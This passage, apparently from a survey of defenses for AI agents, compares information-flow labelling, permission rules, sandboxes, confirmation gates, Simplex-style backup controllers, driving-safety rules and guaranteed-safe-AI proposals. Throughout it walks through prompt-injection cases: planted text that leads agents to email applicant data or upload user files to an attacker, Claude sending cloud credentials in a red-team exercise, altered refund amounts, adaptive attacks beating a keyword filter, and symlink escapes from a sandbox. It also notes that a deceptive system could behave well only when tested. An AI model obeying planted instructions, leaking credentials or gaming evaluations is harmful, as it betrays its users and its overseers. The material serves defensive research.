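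The user accepts or rejects all of a command's file changes together. If a command renames a file and updates a settings file to match, applying only one of the changes would leave the settings pointing to a file that doesn't exist. When FLOWSH blocks a network request, the agent can ask the user for permission and then run the command again.

FLOWSH stores labels with the files, so a document an agent downloads today is still marked untrusted in tomorrow's session. If the monitor loses track of what a command has opened, FLOWSH treats the command as if it may have read anything and gives it the most restrictive label.

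#### How the researchers tested it

Kim and colleagues used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a standard set of command-line problems, and wrote 17 knowledge tasks involving email, calendars, chat and code repositories. They also built 19 attack cases by planting text in the sources that some of the knowledge tasks use. The agent used GPT-6.2 Sol, and each task ran three times under each defense.

The researchers compared FLOWSH with three sandboxes and an agent called "simple labels". The lax sandbox allows everything, the standard one resembles the settings of Claude Code, and the strict one blocks all file changes and allows connections only to software repositories. The simple labels agent tracks labels but treats the output of every shell command as untrusted and secret.

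In half of the experiment, every defense had to request approval for each call it couldn't guarantee was safe. A simulated approver rejected all calls that an attack had influenced and accepted all others.

| Defense | Knowledge tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
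| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Simple labels | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

For each task completed, the lax sandbox needed 5.8 times as many approvals as FLOWSH on the knowledge tasks and 22.5 times as many on Terminal-Bench. FLOWSH's completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. The lax sandbox's approval counts partly reflect the test's rules, because the sandbox allows every operation and can't verify that any of them is safe. Outside the test, a user running a lax sandbox would see no approval requests and have no protection.

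No attack succeeded against any defense in this half, but the perfect approver guarantees that result, so the timing of the questions is more informative. In 39 of the 45 attack runs where the planted text reached the model, FLOWSH's first question was about the attack itself, so the user would not have had to answer any needless questions first.

#### Without anyone to ask

The other half had no approver. The sandboxes allowed whatever their settings permitted, while FLOWSH and the simple-label agent blocked anything they couldn't show to be safe. The researchers also made the worst-case assumption that the attacker dictated the model's output once planted text reached it.

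| Defense | Successful attacks | Knowledge tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 0 of 39 | 47.1% | 2.2% |
| Simple labels | 0 of 32 | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| FLOWSH | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 61.8% |

This is a much better test than most injection benchmarks, because a model that happens to resist the attack can't inflate the result. But it covers only 19 attacks, so it mainly checks that the software enforces its policies.

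FLOWSH's losses were concentrated in tasks that needed both untrusted and secret data. It completed only 6 of 27 runs of these tasks without an approver, and 21 of 27 with one. It completed all 24 runs of knowledge tasks that used only trusted data or only public data. An attacker could steal data in the tasks that mix untrusted and secret data, so a sound check cannot be much more permissive there.

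Other failures come from the implementation. FLOWSH ends every process when its command finishes, but 21 of its 86 failed Terminal-Bench runs with an approver needed a server or virtual machine to keep running in the background. Tasks took 17% to 34% longer in FLOWSH than in the lax sandbox and used 17% to 55% more tokens.

FLOWSH also gives one label to everything from a given server, so it treats all of GitHub as equally trustworthy. In the tests, software repositories counted as trusted, so an agent in a trusted context that installed a malicious package from one of them would stay trusted. It could then be led to send out private data without failing a check.

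### When one agent instructs another

Developers increasingly build systems in which one agent delegates work to others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that CaMeL's protection can fail in such a system even if every agent uses CaMeL.

In one example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A coordinating agent gets the data from a database agent and passes a summary to a notification agent. An attacker has planted a line in the database containing a request to send the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both treat this line as untrusted data, and their plans don't change. The coordinator then writes "send this summary to Julie", followed by the summary, and the notification agent treats the whole message as its user's request. Its planning model interprets the planted line in the summary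 as an instruction and adds a step that emails the data to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If a system has more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data shape an agent's plan, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects the message if any of the instruction text depends on a tool's output. The data is held in variables, which keep their tags and which the receiving agent's planning model never sees.

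The tests covered five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. The average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defense, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. CaMeL ran without any policies on tool calls in all the tests, so the results show only that attackers couldn't change the plan. Attackers could still have supplied a false address to a step already in the plan.

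Most of the drop in task completion comes from CaMeL itself. On AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, CaMeL lowered completion by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85.

### Checking the whole plan before it runs

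CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so an agent may do an hour of work before finding that the last step isn't allowed. But the plan is a complete program, so a verifier can examine it before anything runs.

CaMeLoT, the system by Nikolaou and colleagues, translates the plan into a finite-state machine, a list of the points the plan can reach and the possible moves between them. A standard tool called a model checker then tests whether every path obeys a rule. One of their rules forbids an agent from disconnecting a computer from the network without the security team's approval. If a path breaks the rule, the model checker returns that path, and the planning model uses it to correct the plan, for instance by adding a request for approval.

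This approach can also handle some requirements that no ordinary monitor can enforce. "Every open incident ticket eventually gets closed" is a liveness property, so no unfinished run violates it. The model checker has the whole plan, so it can look for a path that ends with the ticket still open. But it verifies only that the plan includes the right steps, and a step can still fail when the agent carries it out. The translation also allows a loop to repeat any number of times, so CaMeLoT may reject a safe plan because of a path that would never occur.

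*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies the secrecy and trust labels to the whole plan before the agent acts. It also keeps labels between sessions. Suppose an agent stores an invoice with an attacker's account number on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The account number is still labeled untrusted, so the agent can't use it to decide where the money goes.

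Unlike CaMeLoT, SPA doesn't tell the planning model why it rejected a plan, because Girrens and Wang want to prevent the model from revising an unsafe plan until it passes. No attack succeeded against SPA on AgentDojo, but turning on the label checks cut the share of tasks it completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the rejected plans used untrusted data in an action that required trusted data, as many legitimate tasks do.

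## Fixed rules on what a tool call may do

Information-flow control can label all data correctly and still let a harmful action through. In a February 2026 security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so a labelling system would have treated them as trusted.

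A rule about the action itself could have stopped the theft, no matter who gave the instruction. For example, it could let the agent contact only listed servers, or block the agent from the folder that holds the credentials. Similar rules can limit who receives an email, how large a payment can be, or which tools the agent may use without a recorded confirmation.

### Permissions as a list of rules

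Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that compares every tool call with a list of rules. Each rule names one tool, either allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the call's arguments, which are the details the agent fills in, such as a recipient or an amount. A condition can compare numbers, look a value up in a list or match text against a pattern. For each call, Progent follows a fixed procedure:

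1. It collects the rules for the tool in question.
2. If the call matches a "forbid" rule, Progent blocks it.
3. Otherwise, if the call matches an "allow" rule, Progent lets it through.
4. If the call matches no rule, Progent blocks it.

When a rule blocks a tool call, the system can end the task, ask the user to decide, or return an error message to the agent. Progent normally returns a message that gives the reason for the block and repeats the user's request, so the agent can try another way.

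In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The tasks are to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. One of those recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker.

Nobody can write rules by hand for every possible request, so a language model writes the initial rules from the user's request alone. In this example, they allow only one call, a search for an email with the right sender and subject. The agent can't finish the task with that call alone, because it learns what else it needs only when it reads the to-do list. The rules therefore have to change during the task, and the model that proposes the changes reads text that an attacker may have written.

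### Widening and narrowing

Progent treats a proposed change differently depending on whether it adds permissions. Let A(R) be the set of all tool calls that a list of rules R allows. A new list R′ narrows the old one if

A(R′) ⊆ A(R),

which includes the case where nothing changes. Progent applies such a change automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. To tell them apart, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula. The solver looks for a call that R′ allows and R does not.

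**An expansion.** After the agent has read the to-do list, the model proposes to allow three more tools, which read recent emails, look up the user's Slack account and send Slack messages. The old list had no rule for reading recent emails, so it allowed no such call. For this tool, the solver has to test whether

(number of emails = 20) ⇒ false

holds for every possible call. It doesn't, because a request for 20 emails is a counterexample. Progent therefore holds the change until someone approves it.

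**A narrowing.** The agent then looks up the Slack account, which is called "alice", and the model proposes to allow messages to that account only. The old rule allowed any recipient, so the solver tests

(recipient = alice) ⇒ true.

This holds for every call. The other rules are the same as before, so Progent applies the change without asking.

Next, the agent reads the email with the planted instruction. If the instruction leads the model to propose a rule that allows outgoing email, the solver finds another expansion, and the approver can refuse it. Replacing "alice" with an attacker's account would also count as an expansion, because the new list would allow a call that the old one blocked, even though the number of permitted recipients would stay the same.

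Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model that proposes the changes, but the first list or the approver's decision could still be wrong.

### What Progent achieved in tests

With GPT-4o, Progent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same on both. These figures are weak evidence about the solver, because the researchers automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user, so the rules in force were whatever the language model had written. The 1.0% therefore measures a learned judgment about which permissions a task needs, which fixed code then enforced.

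Using the first list without updates lowered attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Attack success fell to zero when a person reviewed the first list and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few questions to answer about them. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

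The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel. Progent isn't designed to stop such attacks, because the user's task requires permission to book a hotel and the attacker only influences which one the agent chooses.

Outside tests have been less favorable. *SecureClaw* reports that in a rerun of AgentDojo with Progent, attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time and the agent completed 59 of the 97 tasks. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested Progent on 60 longer tasks that require the agent to change its plan partway through, as only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do. With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%, but it also reduced utility from 53.3% to 6.7%. The agent had about 33 tools, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo, and the model that wrote the rules struggled to decide which tools were needed. Its mistakes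 accumulated until Progent blocked almost every useful tool.

An attack can also succeed without asking the agent to use a new tool. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 cases in which planted text corrupts the task the agent is already doing. In one, the agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The order record authorizes a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence lists the authorized refund as $1,074.99. If the agent accepts the buyer's figure, it calls the correct tool for the correct customer but enters the wrong amount.

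Here, Progent only reduced attack success from 17.0% to 15.4%, while utility without an attack fell from 95.3% to 74.9%. For the two models that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, Progent blocked only 8 of 116 harmful calls. The task needed the refund tool, and the first rules could not include the correct refund amount because it was in a record the agent had not yet read.

Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important value only from a source authorized to set it, which for the refund is the order record. This rule requires tracking where values come from, as CaMeL does. In this test, CaMeL held attack success to 1.3% but completed only 13.3% of the tasks.

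### Sandboxes

The effects of shell commands are hard to predict, so a sandbox applies the rules through the operating system instead. When a program inside the sandbox tries to open a file or contact a server, the operating system checks the attempt against a list of permissions, regardless of which command started the program or why the agent ran it.

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every file change, shell command and network connection. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which commands can read files but can write only inside the project folder and, by default, can't connect to the network. The agent can mostly work within these limits without asking, and Anthropic reports 84% fewer permission prompts. This reduction shows that one boundary can replace many separate decisions by the user, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stops.

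A rule that restricts an agent to a project folder can fail if the folder contains a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location. If the software checks only the link's own location and then follows it, the agent can reach files outside the folder. The software has to find out where the link leads before it checks the rule. In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic also warns that the sandbox for shell commands doesn't cover the built-in file tools or connections to outside tools, which still run directly on the user's machine.

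#### What the limits cost

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of stricter limits on 12 coding agents. The agents attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, first with no restrictions and then with no administrator rights, mostly read-only folders and a short list of permitted servers. Under the restrictions, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose, by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had both the smallest drop in success and the largest rise in cost.

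Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible because they required something the rules forbade. For another 32, the benchmark's standard solution no longer worked, but the researchers found one that complied. Much of the drop in completed tasks therefore came from agents failing to find a solution the rules allowed. Nobody had told the agents about the rules, and a blocked action produced only an ordinary system error. They often kept trying until time ran out or finished with a wrong answer. Agents that are given a reason for each refusal, as under Progent, might complete more tasks.

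#### Harm through a permitted server

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only approved servers, including Anthropic's own, which the product needs to function. An outside researcher placed a file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and an access key for the researcher's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to that account. The rule allowed the upload because Anthropic's server was approved.

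The rule worked as written, but it limited only which server received the data, and that server holds the accounts of many customers, including the attacker's. Anthropic now advises treating approval of a server as permission to use everything that server can do. Its fix was a narrower rule that lets requests to its server through only if they carry the key issued to that virtual machine.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes how a rule can also lose detail between the policy and the software that enforces it. Suppose a user permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that allows the agent to send any mail. If the agent sends a different document to Bob, the mail service confirms that the credential is genuine and delivers it. In another example, a user authorizes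 one purchase, and the agent delegates it to two helpers, each with permission to buy one item. Both helpers obey their limits, but the user ends up with two items. Preventing this requires a shared record in which a helper reserves the purchase before making it.

### Four defenses under repeated attack

In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) compared four simple defenses for an agent that can transfer money, send emails, delete files and post comments. The testbed had 50 scenarios, 30 with an attack and 20 with a legitimate task, and Yin tried each attack scenario in 12 variants. An attack counted as successful only if it changed something, for example by moving money in the test ledger. The agent ran on DeepSeek's chat model.

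- **Prompt hardening** tells the model to ignore instructions in outside content and never to take a high-risk action without an explicit request from the user.
- **A keyword filter** blocks text that contains words such as "transfer", "delete" or "payment".
- **An argument sandbox** checks the details of each call against lists of permitted recipients, patterns, data types and ranges.
- **A confirmation gate** blocks high-risk tools unless the platform has recorded a confirmation. The model can't write to this record, so a planted claim that "the user confirmed" has no effect.

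Yin also ran attacks that adapted over seven rounds. After each failure, the attacker learned why the defense had blocked the attempt and rewrote the attack.

| Defense | Attack success, fixed attacks | Attack success after seven rounds | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | Not tested | 20 of 20 |
| Keyword filter | 20.0% | 83.3% | 20 of 20 |
| Argument sandbox | 6.7% | 30.0% | 20 of 20 |
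| Confirmation gate | 0% | 0% | 20 of 20 |
| Prompt hardening | 0% | 0% | 0 of 20 |

Prompt hardening and the confirmation gate have the same attack success rate for different reasons. By the seventh round, attacks on the gate had led the model to propose the harmful action in 83.3% of cases, and the gate blocked all of them. With prompt hardening, the model proposed the harmful tool in 36.7% of cases but tended to leave the details blank, so nothing happened. This was one model's behavior under one prompt, and it also prevented every legitimate task.

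This is a small test by one author, who built both the scenarios and the defenses. Zero successes in 30 adaptive cases is alone compatible with a true success rate of about 10%, but for the gate, another reason to expect zero is that the attacker cannot write the record. The testbed also assumed that confirmations were reliable. In another system of this type, cited by Yin, attack success rose from zero to 8.8% when 10% of the confirmations were forged. A later section covers the separate problem of whether a real user's approval means much.

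### Why a deterministic rule may not be sound

The keyword filter is as deterministic as the confirmation gate, but the absence of certain words does not make a transfer harmless. The filter isn't sound, because an attacker can rephrase the instruction and get the same harmful transfer past it. In another of Yin's tests, an attack that posted a tweet got past the filter because its list had no word for posting.

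A good test of a proposed property is whether an attacker can satisfy it and still cause the harm. An attacker can reword an instruction and still cause the harm, but sending stolen money to an approved recipient usually defeats the purpose, so the recipient is a much better thing to check than the wording. The harm must still be stated narrowly, because the argument sandbox can guarantee that no money goes to an unlisted account, but not that the user wanted a transfer to a listed one.

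A sound rule can also fail because the code applies it to too few actions. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Yin combined the argument sandbox with a gate that allowed payments only to the six account numbers already in the bank's records. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time, compared with 4.3% without a defense. The three attacks that succeeded despite the defense all changed the user's password. The gate classed password changes as high-risk, but its rule compared recipients with the list, and a password change has no recipient. The gate also never checked the email tool, because its code looked for a field called "recipient" and the tool's fields were called "recipients", "cc" and "bcc". In both cases the gate allowed the action when it found nothing to check, whereas Progent blocks a call that matches no rule.

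Blocking by default can also make an agent less useful. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, Yin tried a version that blocked any high-risk call without a recognizable target. It stopped all the attacks that worked through tool calls, but utility was 54.6%, compared with 76.4% for an undefended agent. A milder version only completed the list of tools and fields to check. It blocked 28 legitimate emails to the user's wife and one attack.

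One banking task shows the limit of rules that check only the action. The user asks the agent to pay rent to a new landlord, whose account number is the same one the attacker uses in other tasks. Putting that number on the list of allowed accounts lets every planted instruction to pay it succeed, but leaving it off stops the user from paying the rent. The two payments can be identical in every detail, so a rule based only on the call must treat them the same way. Telling them apart requires another fact, such as whether the account number came from the user's request or from a stranger's text.

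## Backup controllers and shields for learned systems

When a gate blocks a payment, the money stays where it is while the agent makes a new plan or the user decides. A car keeps moving even when a check blocks the controller's next action, so something else has to drive. Engineers who build controllers for vehicles and industrial plants therefore add a simpler second controller that takes over automatically when the check fails.

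### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha described this design, called Simplex, in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". An advanced controller, which today might be a neural network, normally runs the system. It performs well but is too complex to verify. A backup controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A switch selects which controller is in charge. According to Crenshaw (2008), the combined system has the safety of the backup controller and the features of the advanced one.

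An older way to make software reliable was to have several teams write different versions, in the hope that they wouldn't all fail together. According to Foo's summary of Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, splitting the development effort this way can make a system more or less reliable, depending on how the versions are combined. Sha found that having one simple, reliable component that secures the critical functions matters more.

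Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. A system runs a fast but unverified sorting program and checks that the output contains the same items in the right order. If the check fails, a slow, verified program sorts the list again. This system can switch programs after a mistake because it still has the original list. A physical system usually can't try again, so it has to switch earlier.

### Why the switch acts before anything looks wrong

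Let H be the set of states in which the named harm has occurred. For a given backup controller, the recoverable set R contains every state from which that controller, if it took over now, would keep the system out of H from then on. The switch lets the advanced controller take an action only if

every state the system could reach up to the next check is in R.

Otherwise the backup takes over. If the system starts in R, then at each check either the advanced controller has kept it inside R or the backup has taken over from a state it can handle. The argument doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so it holds even for a badly trained network.

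Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff. Suppose it travels at 20 meters per second (72 km/h) and the backup controller can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is then

v² / (2b) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 meters.

At 39 meters from the edge, the car is still on the road and may seem safe to its passengers, but the backup can no longer keep it from going over. If the switch checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 meters between checks, so the backup must take over at least 42 meters from the edge.

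Even if the advanced controller had planned to turn off the road 30 meters before the edge, the switch would interrupt it, because the backup can only brake. A more capable backup enlarges R and so reduces these false alarms, but it is harder to verify.

FLOWSH relies on the same principle for file changes, which it can still discard after a command has run.

### A minimum following distance

A self-driving car needs a definition of R that its software can compute many times a second. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They first explain why test driving can't show that a car is safe enough. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per million hours. The researchers think society will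 expect machines to be 1,000 times safer, with one fatal accident per billion hours, or per 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. By the rule of thumb used for auto mode, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 90 billion miles without a fatal accident. Any change to the planning software would mean starting the test again.

Simulated driving is cheaper, but the simulator must correctly predict how people react. Even if its accident rate matches reality for one version of the software, a new version might, once in 100 million cases, do something odd that confuses human drivers. If the simulated drivers don't get confused, the test misses the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that validating the simulator is as hard as validating the driving software.

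Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) replaces the judgment "this looks like safe driving" with a set of mathematical rules. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes this as breaking safety down into "concrete and checkable conditions". The rules are meant to keep the car from causing an accident, and they are an interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. They don't guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, since a car surrounded by traffic can't stop others from hitting it.

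#### The formula

One rule is not to hit another car from behind. The calculation assumes that the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes some time to respond, may be accelerating during that time, and then brakes less hard than the front car. Under these assumptions, the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped. The minimum safe gap is therefore the rear car's total stopping distance minus the front car's:

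d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a while responding and then brakes by at least b_r, and the front car brakes by at most b_f.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². (These values are only for illustration.) During the response time, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 meters and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs 22² / 8 = 60.5 meters to stop. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 meters. The minimum gap is

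21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 meters.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds | 40.4 m |
| The rear car brakes by at least 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| The front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 81.5 m |

As *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) summarizes the rule, a car at a safe distance may accelerate or brake freely within its limits. When the gap becomes too small, the car must carry out a fixed "proper response". For a car following another, this means braking at a rate of at least b_r after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. In Simplex terms, the braking maneuver is the backup controller, and the states with a large enough gap are recoverable.

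Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following the rule never hits the car in front. Each dangerous period begins from a safe gap, and the proper response ends it without a collision. The software can treat every nearby car separately and obey the strictest of the resulting limits, so the check stays fast in heavy traffic.

#### What it assumes about other drivers

The basic proof assumes that the front car never reverses and never brakes harder than b_f. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs a gap of 61.5 meters but has only 56.5. In the worst case the rule allows, it hits the stopped car at about 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h, even though its software followed the rule.

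A larger b_f makes such cases rarer but keeps cars further apart. At the extreme, every car treats the one in front as if it were standing still, and traffic can't flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should choose the values, because they determine what drivers may assume about one another. The values can differ between robotic and human drivers, and between dry and icy roads.

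The car's software estimates the gap and the speeds from sensor data, and it can make mistakes. The formula can't correct for a truck that the car has failed to detect. Mobileye proposes having at least two independent systems detect each object, which the researchers estimate would reduce the data needed for validation to about 100,000 hours of driving. That estimate depends on the systems not failing for the same reason, such as thick fog.

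### How a program can compute a shield

A single formula can describe the recoverable set for a car following another in a lane. For more complicated rules, Alshiekh and colleagues have a program work the set out. They apply this to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such a learner may do damage during training, because it discovers that an action is bad by trying it. Their "shield" keeps it from violating a stated rule both during training and afterwards:

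1. An engineer writes the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. For example, G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so G(r ∨ Xg) requires that, at every step, either r holds now or g holds one step later.
2. A program translates the rule into an automaton like the ones Schneider used for monitors. The rule must be a safety property in that technical sense.
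3. The engineer supplies a rough model, with finitely many states, of how the surroundings may respond to each action.
4. The program combines the automaton and the model into a game between the learner and its surroundings. The surroundings win if they can ever force a violation. Working backwards from the violations, the program discards every state from which the surroundings can force a win. The remaining states form the winning region.
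5. The shield permits an action only if the game is certain to stay in the winning region.

A shield might have to keep the level of a water tank between 1 and 10 liters. Each second, an open valve adds 2 liters, and users draw either nothing or 1 liter. Once the valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds. If the learner opens it at 5 liters and nobody draws water, the tank will contain 11 liters three seconds later. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve at 5 liters or more, even though 5 liters is well within the limits. At 1 liter, it requires the learner to open the valve, since users might draw the last liter. At 2, 3 or 4 liters, the learner can choose.

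The winning region is the recoverable set for the best backup strategy in the model. Simplex uses the recoverable set of one particular backup controller, which may be smaller, so a shield can leave the learner more freedom. Alshiekh and colleagues designed their shield to interfere only when an action could endanger safety. It can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one.

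Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on several simulated problems, and the shielded learners outperformed the unshielded ones on all of them. A shielded learner doesn't have to use training time discovering the disastrous mistakes that its shield prevents.

The main drawback is that somebody has to provide the model. It can be much simpler than reality, but it must include everything the real surroundings might do that matters to the rule. If users of the tank can draw 3 liters a second and the model doesn't allow for it, the level can fall from 1 liter to zero with the valve open and the shield working as designed.

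### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar approach for AI systems in general, including future ones more intelligent than people. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
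- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The verifier's result may be a proof covering every input or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Where neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of that limit if the estimate converges as the verifier uses more computing power.

The following-distance rule is a small example of all three. Its world model is the equations for two braking cars, its specification is that the rear car never hits the front one, and the induction proof serves as its verifier.

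Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive system could also recognize a test and behave well only during the test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the current state of AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but after engineers developed a deeper theory, the failure rate dropped below 0.4% per decade.

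#### Where the hard judgment goes

One objection is that the proof is the easier part, and the hard judgment has only moved into the world model and the specification. A specification that forbids harming people must define "harm" and "cause". Dalrymple and colleagues agree that neither is easy to formalize in general, although theoretical proposals exist.

The world model is at least as difficult. By their definition, it should cover all future effects relevant to the specification. For a car in a lane, that means positions, speeds and brakes, but for an AI system that advises a government or designs a drug, it could mean the behavior of millions of people or the chemistry of the human body. Mobileye's argument about simulators applies too, because a model that correctly predicted the effects of one system may be wrong about another that acts differently. A system that searches for the best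 plan according to the model may even tend to choose plans that look good only because the model is wrong.

Proponents reply that the model can over-approximate, which means allowing for everything that might happen and some things that can't, instead of predicting what will happen. The following-distance rule needs only a limit on how hard the driver in front might brake, not a prediction of whether they will. Engineers can also define harm for one setting at a time, or check a system against several specifications in case one is wrong.

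This is a good answer where someone can state such limits and still leave room for useful actions. But loosening the limits makes the system more restrictive, as the last row of the following-distance table shows. If the world model allowed for every possible reaction to a piece of advice, the system probably couldn't give any. The answer is therefore much more convincing for a power grid than for a general-purpose assistant.

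Nora Ammann, who also worked on the 2024 proposal, gives a further reply in *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan published in May 2026. Ammann accepts that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People can then focus on auditing those, using tools that reveal hidden assumptions and unexpected cases, and leave the proofs to a program. Ammann also wants monitors that compare what happens in operation with the world model and report any mismatch. By the reasoning behind Simplex, such a report prevents harm only if it arrives while a backup can still recover.

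### The Safeguarded AI program

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, the largest attempt so far to put these ideas into practice. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds it with £59 million, and it runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, its first director, is now a technical adviser.

ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". The program has since changed direction twice.

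In November 2025, ARIA canceled a planned project to train specialized AI systems to use its tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for the project went to the tools for modeling and proof.

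ARIA later dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The planned demonstrations were meant to show a safer way to release powerful AI than a general chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that assumption proved false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the program now aims to make society's critical systems harder to attack.

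ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from code on millions of Android devices to the containment of AI agents. Ammann's plan still lists the earlier design, which is essentially Simplex, as a possible later application. Physical systems would have a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, which together would have a certified guarantee.

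### What AI-written proofs cost

Formal guarantees used to take too much work for most software. The standard example is seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, SoTA Letters, 2026) puts the work at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the main proofs were around 165,000 lines long, and that updating them after the team added one feature took about a person-year.

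AI agents have sharply reduced the effort of verifying software. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report verifying xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system with 6,657 lines of code, in 102 days (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). Agents wrote almost 1.3 million lines of proofs and supporting definitions. The two researchers designed the overall approach and wrote prompts totaling about three times the length of their paper. Whenever they changed the kernel, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. A proof checker checks the proofs, so the researchers don't have to read them.

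These projects proved different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The xv6 theorem covers only safety properties. For example, it shows that a certain typed command can produce only the right output or a listed error, but not that any output will ever appear. It also doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another, which would matter for confining an AI agent.

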